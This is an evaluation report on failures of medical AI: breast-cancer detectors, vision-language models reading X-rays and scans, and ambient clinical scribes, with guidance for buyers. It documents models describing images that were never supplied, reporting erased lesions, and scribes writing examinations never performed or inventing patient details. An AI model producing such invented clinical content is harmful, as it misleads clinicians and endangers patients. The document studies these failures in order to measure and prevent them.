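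The researchers monitored the recall rate because they did not yet know which women would turn out to have cancer. The rate is available quickly but is hard to interpret on its own. In London, the detector flagged too many women but still ranked them well by likelihood of cancer. On the Swiss Philips machine, it flagged few women and missed a third of the cancers, but a manager looking only at workload might have mistaken the low number of flags for good performance.

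Suppliers' accuracy figures may not hold at a new site either. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues tested a detector on 100 local examinations in Moscow before its wider use (*Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, 2026). The developer had declared a specificity of 88%, but the first test measured 70%. Because only 50 of the women were free of cancer, the true figure could have been anywhere from 57% to 83%, which is still below the developer's figure.

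### Implants and earlier surgery

A breast implant blocks X-rays and hides part of the breast, so radiographers usually take extra views with the implant pushed back. Surgery leaves scars and distorted tissue that can resemble cancer. Both produce images unlike most in a typical training set.

Some developers, including Google, exclude mammograms with implants. Google's system also rejects examinations with missing or additional views. Excluding implants works only if the software can identify which mammograms have them. If it relies on a radiographer to tick a box and the radiographer forgets, the software returns an ordinary-looking score. Signs of failure are software marks along the edge of an implant or a scar, and any score for a woman whom the intended use excludes.

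Earlier breast surgery is easy to overlook because it is so common. In the Swiss programme, 6.7% of women reported having had it, including breast reductions and the removal of harmless lumps. If cancer was as common among these women as among the others, they account for about nine of the study's 130 cancers, which is too few to calculate a useful sensitivity.

### Shortcuts learned from the training data

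Training rewards a network for separating cancer images from the rest, whatever features it uses. Suppose a developer collects most of its cancer mammograms from a specialist hospital with one make of scanner, and most of its healthy ones from screening vans with another. The network can then do well by recognising the scanner. Similarly, a skin-cancer detector may learn to look for ink if dermatologists draw around the moles that worry them before photographing them, and a lung-cancer detector may learn which hospital's scans contain the most tumours.

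Schurz and colleagues showed how a similar imbalance distorts a test, although they did not look for shortcuts inside their three systems. When they took the cancers from Philips machines and the healthy women from GE machines, all three systems appeared better than they were. The opposite pairing made them look worse. Combining cancers from 2008–2010 with healthy women from 2017–2019 also inflated the AUC, mainly because the machines and their software had changed in between. If a developer made the same mistake in both the training data and the test data, the result would look excellent and the test would not reveal the mistake.

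The clearest sign of a shortcut is a sharp drop in performance at a hospital that supplied no training data. Another is a high score with the mark in the wrong place. Google's detector flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It picked the correct breast in 88% of those cases but marked the lesion in only 58%. A misplaced mark does not prove that the network used a shortcut, since an early tumour may have no clear outline. Still, a hospital that counts every flagged woman with cancer as a success will count detections that no radiologist could have acted on.

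### Images the software cannot process

Some mammograms get no result from the detector. Blum and colleagues started with 28,016 and lost 485 (1.7%) to technical faults or incomplete images. They also excluded 4,256 from a site whose machine was incompatible with the detector for most of the study period. The sensitivity figures include none of these women, so the published accuracy applies only to images the detector processed.

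Vasilev and colleagues logged two kinds of processing failure in Moscow. The software analysed none of the four standard images in a complete failure and only some of them in a partial failure. The average failure rate fell from 3.0% to 0.8% as the developer issued updates, although the rate reached 11.1% in one of the 25 months. Faulty machine settings, the hospital's image archive and the supplier's servers probably all contributed to the peaks.

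A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one because the radiologist gets a result that looks complete. A complete failure can also go unnoticed if an unprocessed mammogram looks the same on screen as one with no suspicious findings. If 2% of 10,000 mammograms failed like this, 200 women would appear to have no suspicious findings, and on average one of them would have cancer. Before using the software on patients, a hospital should send it an incomplete set of images and check what appears on the radiologist's screen.

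### How a good average hides a bad subgroup

Many of these failures affect a small share of women, so they barely move the overall figures. Here is an invented detector in a programme of 100,000 women:

| | Women | Cancers | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dense breasts | 5,000 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All other women | 95,000 | 550 | 506 | 92% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 600 | 536 | 89% |

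The programme would report a sensitivity of 89%, although the detector missed two in five cancers in women with extremely dense breasts. Even if it missed all 50 cancers in these women, overall sensitivity would still be 84%. The problem can be just as hard to see in the overall AUC, which hardly changed when Schurz and colleagues removed the densest breasts from their data.

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used two public collections of mammograms to look for subgroups in which detection models perform worse. They tested research models, not commercial products. They trained their own model for the 217,672 images from Emory University in Atlanta, and it reached an AUC of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 68%. Sensitivity was only 51% among white patients aged 80 or over. The model's flags were also wrong somewhat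 more often for Black patients than for others.

In the Emory data, the model's AUC rose with patients' age while its sensitivity fell. The model ranked older patients' images more accurately, but with the same threshold for all ages, it missed a larger share of their suspicious findings. Comparing only the AUCs would have suggested that the model worked best for older patients. A separate threshold for patients aged 80 or over raised sensitivity by less than five points.

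The other collection contains 54,706 images from two sites, released by the Radiological Society of North America for a competition. The competition's best model had a sensitivity about 14 percentage points lower at one site than at the other, even though the site with the lower sensitivity had supplied more of the training images.

Sensitivity fell as breast density rose in the competition data, but in the Emory data it was higher in the densest breasts than in the least dense. The most likely reason is that the two collections define a positive case differently. The competition data record whether the patient had cancer. For the Emory images, the researchers counted a case as positive if a radiologist had rated it as suspicious or worse. If dense tissue hid a cancer from the radiologist, the image counted as negative, and the model was marked correct if it missed the cancer too. A hospital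 that checks a detector against its own radiologists' opinions will also overlook cancers that both the radiologists and the detector miss.

Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density in their NHS data. However, the data included only 21 cancers in women of mixed ethnicity, too few to show that the detector works as well for them as for other women. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier how many cancers each subgroup percentage is based on.

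## How vision-language models fail on medical images

A vision-language model can write a whole report that barely depends on the image, because it can also draw on the wording of the request and what it learned from other reports. A specialised detector, by contrast, computes its score from the image, even when it misses a cancer.

Developers train these models to predict the text that accompanies an image. After "The heart size is", the word "normal" is a good guess for most chest X-rays, so a model can often be right in training without using the picture. The request can also hint at the answer. A doctor who asks "Is there a mass in the right breast?" usually has a reason, so "yes" is a better guess than it would be for a woman picked at random. The model can fill gaps with findings that were common in its training data. Its output sounds like a radiologist's writing because it learned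 from sentences radiologists wrote.

### Taking the image away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmark testers commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images of several kinds, melanoma and carcinoma were among its most common answers, so a failed upload could produce a cancer diagnosis.

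Four of these models also kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy, on average, without the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

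Substituting a real image from a different patient is a more informative test than removing the image, because a model may give a default answer without one.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight publicly downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The questions covered findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, not cancer diagnoses. Five systems received the X-ray and the question, two received only the question, and one, a simple image classifier, received only the X-ray.

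The researchers kept each question the same and swapped the X-ray twice. The first replacement came from a patient with the same status for the finding in question (both had pneumonia, say, or neither did), and the second from a patient with the opposite status. A perfect reader would keep a correct answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

| System | Correct answers that changed, same status | Correct answers that changed, opposite status | Balanced accuracy where the image matters |
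|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 0% | 0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers when the X-ray was swapped, but about as often when the finding's status stayed the same as when it reversed. The three other models that received both image and question did use the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap that made those answers wrong.

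Much of this was not visible in ordinary accuracy scores. MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an X-ray, answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the models that did receive X-rays. On a subset in which every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

The researchers also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B, while a black box in a corner changed only 3% to 10%. Covering the marked region changed only 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that a model ignores the finding. The swap is the better test because evidence often remains outside the box.

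Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw sharper images, which may account for part of their lead. All three radiologists also read 80 harder cases and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on these cases, but all 80 patients had the finding, so a model could get a perfect score by reporting it every time. A supplier's claim that its model outperforms radiologists means little unless the test included many patients without the finding.

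A system's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, did not help identify bad answers. Among the systems with a usable figure, average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%. Average confidence was lower for correct answers that depended on the marked region than for correct answers that did not, so accepting only the most confident answers could favour those that relied least on the visible finding.

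### Erasing the lesion from the image

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on nine commercial models from late 2026. They erased a lesion, filled the gap with matching tissue and left the rest of the image unchanged. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the original image and left the lesion intact. A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing would fail on this second image.

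The 219 images with lesions included polyps seen at colonoscopy, brain tumours on MRI, breast lesions on ultrasound and findings on chest X-rays. The test is therefore more directly relevant to cancer than the X-ray swaps, but it contained no mammograms. The table shows one model from each company.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the lesion was present | 87.4% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
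| Still reported the finding after erasure | 41.1% | 53.9% | 58.9% |
| Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | 9.0% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

All nine models still reported the finding on at least 41.1% of the images from which it had been erased, and the worst did so on 61.6%. When given a plain grey image, none reported a finding and all nine asked for a better image. This looks like an improvement on the models of late 2025, although these models were explicitly allowed to ask. The grey-image result also means that something left in the erased images prompted the false reports, perhaps the surrounding tissue or a surgical instrument.

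Some of the erased images still showed the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of them without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models together reported the finding 43.3% of the time. The models do therefore report findings that have been removed, but the rates in the table also include some correct readings of badly erased lesions.

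Unedited images avoid this problem. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, one frame with a polyp and one without, and asked the same question about both. Gemini 4 Argon said there was no polyp or declined to decide on 78.6% of the frames without a polyp, but also on 32.0% of the frames with one. GPT-6 Astra did so on 68.0% and 35.9%, respectively.

The researchers tried to fix this with a warning, worked examples, the highest reasoning setting and sharper images, but the three models in the table still reported at least 36.8% of the erased lesions.

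The researchers trained a small model on erased images, which helped mainly on the erasure test. The model reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present. But it did no better on the unedited colonoscopy pairs than the model it was built from, and it answered "absent" on all 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs from a collection it had not seen in training. A supplier could likewise train a model to pass an erasure test without making it better at reading unedited images.

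### Findings invented on normal X-rays

Yes-or-no questions don't show what happens when a model writes freely. In *HalluCXR* (2026), Wang and Li gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked them to describe all the findings in each, say whether a named finding was present, and list the possible diagnoses. The 15,408 answers were about general chest findings. The first column below covers the 153 normal X-rays, which had no findings to omit, so all the errors in it are inventions.

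| Model | Answers on normal X-rays with an invented finding | Inventions, all X-rays | Omissions, all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 6,143 | 1,061 |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 4,309 | 2,618 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 2,845 | 2,864 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 4,039 | 1,303 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 3,430 | 2,860 |
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 1,794 | 2,836 |

Each model gave 2,568 answers, and one answer could contain several errors. Five of the six models often invented findings on normal X-rays. The exception, BiomedCLIP, picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing text. The models were asked for possible diagnoses, which invites speculation and raises the rates. Newer versions have replaced both commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, so these figures can't be used to judge products now on sale.

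The models tended to invent common findings and omit rarer ones. The invention rate was 29.6% for lung opacity (a hazy area) and 28.2% for fluid around the lung. The omission rate was 75.0% for fractures and 71.2% for collapsed lungs. The same tendency would be dangerous in screening, where cancer is rare, but Wang and Li did not test for it there.

Gemini 3 Flash did little better than guessing on the questions about a named finding, with a balanced accuracy of 52.7%. Its error rate was only 20.8%, but the right answer to 79% of those questions was yes, so always answering yes would have given an error rate of 21%.

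The reliability of these numbers depends on how Wang and Li detected errors. Software compared the findings in each answer with labels taken from the original radiology report. Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics, not radiology, checked 250 answers by hand. The software caught 94.3% of the answers with errors, and 97.6% of the answers it flagged did contain an error.

The counts of inventions and omissions are less reliable because, for every model except GPT-5.1, they come from an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output for errors. In 210 answers checked by hand, the judge flagged 171 of the 172 with errors but also 34 of the 38 without any. It probably inflated the counts, as well as Wang and Li's headline figure that up to 80.2% of a model's answers contained a clinically dangerous error.

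Requiring several models to agree on a finding reduces inventions but increases omissions. When the researchers accepted a finding reported by any of the six models, the invention rate was 32.9% and the omission rate was 12.4%. When they required three models to agree, the invention rate fell to 5.4% but the omission rate rose to 53.0%.

### From the wrong place to the wrong diagnosis

A radiologist reading a cancer scan locates the anatomy, looks for lesions, describes them and then reaches a diagnosis. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on each step separately, using PET/CT scans of cancer patients. These scans combine a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer with a CT image of the anatomy. The models had to decide whether a statement matched the scan. The scores below combine the share of false statements that a model rejected with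 the share of statements it rejected that were false. A perfect score is 1.

| Step | Example of a false statement | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating anatomy | Kidneys in a scan of the head and neck | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Identifying lesions | A lesion where there is none | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Describing lesions | The wrong size | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Reaching a diagnosis | A disease the scan does not support | 0.71 | 0.73 |

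Half of the statements in the last two steps are false, so a model that rejected every one of them would score 0.67, and these models did little better. Both are now old, and we can't infer precisely from their scores how their successors would perform. The pattern is still useful because both models would have looked almost perfect if they had only been tested on identifying the part of the body in a scan.

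Nguyen and colleagues also showed how one error could lead to another. They gave models false statements, each with a plausible but wrong explanation written by a clinician. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% of the false statements with these explanations, down from 88% without them. A wrong location early in a draft report might make a wrong diagnosis more likely in the same way, though this is an inference, since the models were judging statements and not writing reports. Giving models correct information from the previous step helped some and made others worse.

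### Wrong sides, wrong sizes and reworded questions

A draft that correctly identifies a cancer can still do harm if it gets the side or size wrong. If it names the wrong breast, the clinic may examine or biopsy the wrong side, and a wrong measurement can change the stage of the disease and the treatment. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) lists both among the documented errors. In HalluCXR, the LLM judge counted 1,299 errors of side or location across five models. InternVL2 made 578 of them and Gemini 3 Flash made 47, so buyers have to measure these errors for each product.

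Having a second model proofread the draft may not reliably catch such errors. Lotfinia and colleagues tested something close to this with 696 sentences from X-ray reports, most of which contained a planted error such as a changed location or severity. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B distinguished true sentences from false ones no better than the text-only model, which was not given the X-rays.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question until the researchers dropped the instruction to reply with a single word. It then returned mostly empty answers, and the scoring software counted the few it could read as no, including the meaningless sentence "The chest No. is a reference number". In the erasure test, the nine late-2026 models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when the question mentioned a polyp and 52.4% when it asked about any abnormality.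 Wording may explain only part of that gap, because the two questions were asked about different images, and "yes" would be correct for the broader question if an image still showed another abnormality.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a cleaner method, developed on everyday pictures. The tester asks a model several versions of a question about the same image, so any difference in accuracy must come from the wording. A hospital could do the same with mammograms.

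### Draft reports in live use

Some hospitals already use AI to draft radiology reports, with better results than the benchmarks suggest. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed a 12-hospital American health system from November 2023 to April 2024. Its radiologists used AI drafts for 11,980 X-ray studies, and the average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Their colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of an equal number written earlier without AI.

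The health system had built the model from its own images and reports, so the results may not carry over to a general chatbot. Radiologists also edited the drafts heavily, making changes equal to about 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and about 63% for other X-rays. The quality of the finished reports therefore reflects the combined work of the radiologist and the model, and is little guide to how often the drafts were wrong.

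A separate part of the study assessed the drafts alone, searching 97,651 of them for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed prompt attention. The system caught 24 of the 33 cases. The other nine drafts reported no significant collapse. Radiologists had described eight of these nine collapses as small, suspected or uncertain. Many early cancers look like this too.

Other evidence on drafts is mostly about speed. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey) reports an efficiency gain of nearly a quarter across 52,230 CT studies. Radiologists who tried the model in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported that their average time per scan fell from 26 to 13 minutes, but its developers say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation. One large chest X-ray study, cited in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*,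 compared unedited drafts with radiologists' reports. Reviewers accepted 70.5% of the drafts and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They identified missed findings in 18.5% of the drafts and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) describes a different design, used at a hospital in Singapore. A specialised detector suggested findings on chest X-rays, each with a probability and a coloured map of its location. The radiologist accepted or rejected each one, and a template turned the accepted findings into a report. Radiologists removed at least one suggestion in 46.7% of 1,054 cases. Agreement was lowest, at 78.2%, for lung nodules, the finding most relevant to cancer. Because each suggestion was separate, radiologists could reject those they judged wrong without searching for them in a paragraph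 of fluent text.

### What to ask for before buying

A buyer should ask for results on screening mammograms from machines like its own, with biopsies and later diagnoses as the ground truth. The supplier must decide before the test which sentences count as a flag. "Suspicious mass" clearly does, but "cannot exclude malignancy" is ambiguous, and a supplier that decides afterwards can choose the reading that gives the better score. The supplier should also report how the model scores on the same questions without the images, because only the improvement over that score can come from the mammograms.

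The buyer should then run its own swap test with unedited images. For example, it could pair a mammogram that shows cancer with one taken several years earlier from the same woman, which a radiologist has confirmed is clear. The buyer should give the model the same request for both images, in three wordings, and check that the answer changes with the image but not with the wording. It should also send a request with no image and one with a blank image, and reject any product that describes a breast in reply to either.

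For full reports, radiologists should count invented and omitted findings separately and check the side, position and size of every lesion. They need the unedited drafts to do this, so the contract should require the supplier to keep each draft alongside the signed report. The contract should also require the supplier to allow these tests to be repeated before it changes the model.

Finally, the supplier should show that the model finds cancers that a specialised detector and a radiologist working together would miss, without many more false alarms. Of the tests on cancer-related images, those by Gurram and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing this, but neither used mammograms. Until a supplier has this evidence, a clinic can use a language model to write up a radiologist's own findings while keeping it out of the decision about whether a woman has cancer.

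## How ambient scribes fail, and how to count the errors

An error can enter a scribe's note at the recording, transcription or drafting step, and the remedy depends on which one. A better microphone helps with misheard drug names but won't stop a language model from leaving out diagnoses. To find the step, a reviewer checks the recording, the transcript and the draft, in that order, until one is wrong. If all three are right but the patient's record is wrong, somebody introduced the error while editing or copying.

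Patients have reported some of the clearest cases. Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, issued a warning about scribes in August 2026, and *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) described four of the errors that led to it. A month earlier, Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) had drawn on 44 stories from people who chose to answer a survey. One patient, who works in healthcare, spotted a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. Staff eventually corrected it, but told the patient it was a typo. These stories show that errors reach real records, but not how often.

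### Misheard and missing words

Speech recognition picks the most likely words for a stretch of sound, so it easily confuses drugs with similar names. In one of the Healthwatch cases, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error in tests of three commercial scribes. Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Doctors use both for itchy skin, so the mistake would not look odd in the note.

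Omitting a word can be worse than getting one wrong. Another patient in the Healthwatch cases read in a scribe's text that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination". Either the speech recognition or the language model could have dropped "null", and finding out which would require both the recording and the transcript.

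In one chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues tested, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The safe output would have been a gap with a prompt to ask the patient again.

### Facts attached to the wrong person

In a Californian pilot, described below, one doctor found that the scribe had listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A wrong speaker label can cause this kind of mistake, but the language model can also make it when the labels are right. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, a scribe recorded a patient's maternal grandmother's breast cancer as her mother's. Because a mother is a closer relative, this error would change an estimate of the patient's risk.

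In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) grouped the comments that doctors in a large American hospital system sent from inside one scribe's app during live use. Of the 390 safety-related comments, 18.5% were about medicines and 9.5% were about misattributed statements or mistaken identities. These are shares of comments, not error rates. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments and one sent 151.

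### Retracted plans and lost uncertainty

People in a consultation propose things, take them back, and mention what might happen. A note consists mostly of unqualified statements, so the language model has to identify which remarks still held at the end.

In one simulated American consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately withdrew it, saying "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three products still recorded the thumb splint as treatment the patient had received. A checker that only looks for each statement somewhere in the transcript would pass this note, because the clinician did say the words. Fox and colleagues could not fit the error into any category from earlier research. A single consultation can't show how often the error occurs, but it is enough reason to test for it.

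Scribes also record things that were only planned or discussed as if they had happened. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as performed in clinic when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. The same product recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In a third case, a clinician warned about the kind of rash that can mean meningitis, and the draft read as though the patient had that rash.

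A scribe can also record a possible diagnosis as a definite one. If it turns the breast-lump patient's question about an infection into a diagnosis, the next doctor may treat the infection and not look for other causes. A reviewer can test for this by checking who said each diagnosis in the note, and how firmly.

### Sections filled without evidence

Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The draft still contained an examination section, which presented the patient's description of the rash as the clinician's observation. A note template with an "examination" heading probably encourages this, though Fox and colleagues did not test the cause.

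They found such examinations in ten consultations but could not calculate a rate, because they had no reliable list of the other telephone consultations.

The products also filled other gaps. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". Where a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Pain that "started yesterday" was recorded with a calendar date and a time of day.

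### Omissions

In one Healthwatch case, a summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. Some notes recorded a new prescription but not the patient's answer about allergies. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis. When the clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the advice but not the diagnosis. That product had received a written transcript instead of audio, so mishearing can't be the cause. The omissions occurred with both note templates that the researchers tried.

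Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a clinician to catch. Biro (2025) points out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a wrong statement is visible on the screen, but a clinician has to remember the conversation to notice an omission. This is harder for a doctor who reviews a whole morning's notes at lunchtime, after several conversations.

### The August 2026 census

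Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products, mostly in August 2026, and counted the errors. None was live care. In 57, British clinicians had talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. Two products listened to replayed audio. The third received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation, for a total of 565 notes across the three products.

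AI models did nearly all the checking. One model searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived include many duplicates, because several searches could find the same mistake. The researchers estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

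Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one confirmed error. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in the choice of consultations, is 27.0% to 35.6%. The products had no access to patient records, so they could not look up a patient's name or sex. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still had an error (95% interval 20.8% to 29.0%). A scribe connected to patient records might have a different rate, because the records might not prevent every invented identity or date and might prevent other kinds of error.

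The rate for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. These figures don't show which product is better, because the one with the lowest rate was given clean transcripts. The rate also depended on the material, and was 43.4% for the acted British consultations but below 20% for the scenarios the researchers wrote. A clinic with a different mix of patients should expect a different rate.

The researchers did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they gain if buyers worry about scribe errors. They used none of Composo's products in the study and published their prompts and findings. They did not publish the notes or name the scribes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

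Fox, a physician, reviewed a random sample of 21 confirmed errors without knowing which items the models had confirmed, and agreed with 20. A clinician with no other part in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the two of them also accepted as errors all 13 items in their samples that the models had rejected, including the meningitis rash. The study can't show whether the models were stricter than an ordinary clinician or whether clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

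### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewing models. They had one of the two models review 115 of the notes again, which contained 1,295 possible errors, and changed only the instructions.

The original instruction was for the model to reject a possible error if there was any reasonable defence of the note, or if in doubt. The new instruction, which was closer to everyday practice, was to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

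| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Everyday | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore look mostly clean or almost all faulty, depending on one paragraph of instructions. Changing the model had a much smaller effect. There is no true error rate until someone decides what counts as an error, so neither extreme is the true rate.

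The instruction also affects which errors appear to be common. With the sceptical instruction, the models confirmed 4.3% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, compared with 88.5% with the everyday instruction. A sceptical reviewer also tends to reject suspected omissions, because one can nearly always argue that the note didn't need the detail. Across the whole census, the models confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, but a doctor who looks under "allergies" may still miss an allergy mentioned in the social history.

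Suppliers face the same choices when they test their own products. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's research team that reduced the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%, in the same set of notes, by no longer counting clinically reasonable inferences as hallucinations.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study that they cite, which also came from people linked to a supplier, 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes contained a hallucination. If such errors were spread at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, which is much closer to one note in three than the per-sentence rate suggests.

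### Doctors checking their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained something that somebody had said but that the scribe had misattributed or should have left out. Four drafts (1.1%) had wording or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

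The doctors rated each error from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for a risk of serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it.

| Severity | Example | Drafts with an omission at this level | Drafts with a hallucination at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Told the patient to continue the current metformin dose, wrongly | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Stated that the patient had diabetes, wrongly | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Stated that the patient was on methadone, wrongly | 12 | 14 |
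| 2 | Reported a heart tracing as a heart ultrasound | 17 | 10 |
| 1 | Left out a discussion of supplements | 28 | 8 |

In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often serious, with 9 of 41 rated at least 4, compared with 7 of 64 omissions. These counts are small, and each doctor used personal judgement to apply the scale. One doctor gave a 0 to invented advice about substance abuse, which another might have considered serious. The published totals also combine errors rated 0 with drafts that had no errors.

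Taylor's figures probably understate omissions, because the doctors worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, without a recording. They had volunteered to try the scribe, and most assessed fewer drafts than the 20 requested. The average share of words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 143 of the 960 notes with editing data had no edits.

### Two products reading the same scripts

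Biro tested two commercial scribes with 11 scripts based on real appointments. A researcher read the patient's lines and a trainee doctor read the doctor's, and the trainees then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. The second product more often included irrelevant or misplaced text.

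The three studies are easier to compare side by side.

| | Fox and colleagues | Taylor | Biro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | Acted, simulated or written for the test | Real visits | Scripts based on real visits |
| Notes assessed | 565 | 356 | 44 |
| Who judged the errors | AI models told to be sceptical | Doctors checking their own visits from memory | Trainees who had just read the script aloud |
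| Notes with any error | 31.3% | 32% (rated 1 or higher) | 70% |
| Notes with an omission | 15.4% | 18% | Not reported |
| Omissions as a share of all errors | 23.1% | 45% | 83% and 54% |
| Human-written notes for comparison | None | None | None |

About a third of notes had an error in each of the first two columns, but this agreement is probably a coincidence. One study used sceptical models with the full transcript, and the other relied on busy doctors' memories, so each method misses errors that the other would catch. Biro's figures may be higher partly because the trainees had just spoken the doctor's lines and were well placed to notice what was missing. The choice of product also affects the figures. The same people judged both of Biro's products, and the shares of omissions still differed by 29 percentage points.

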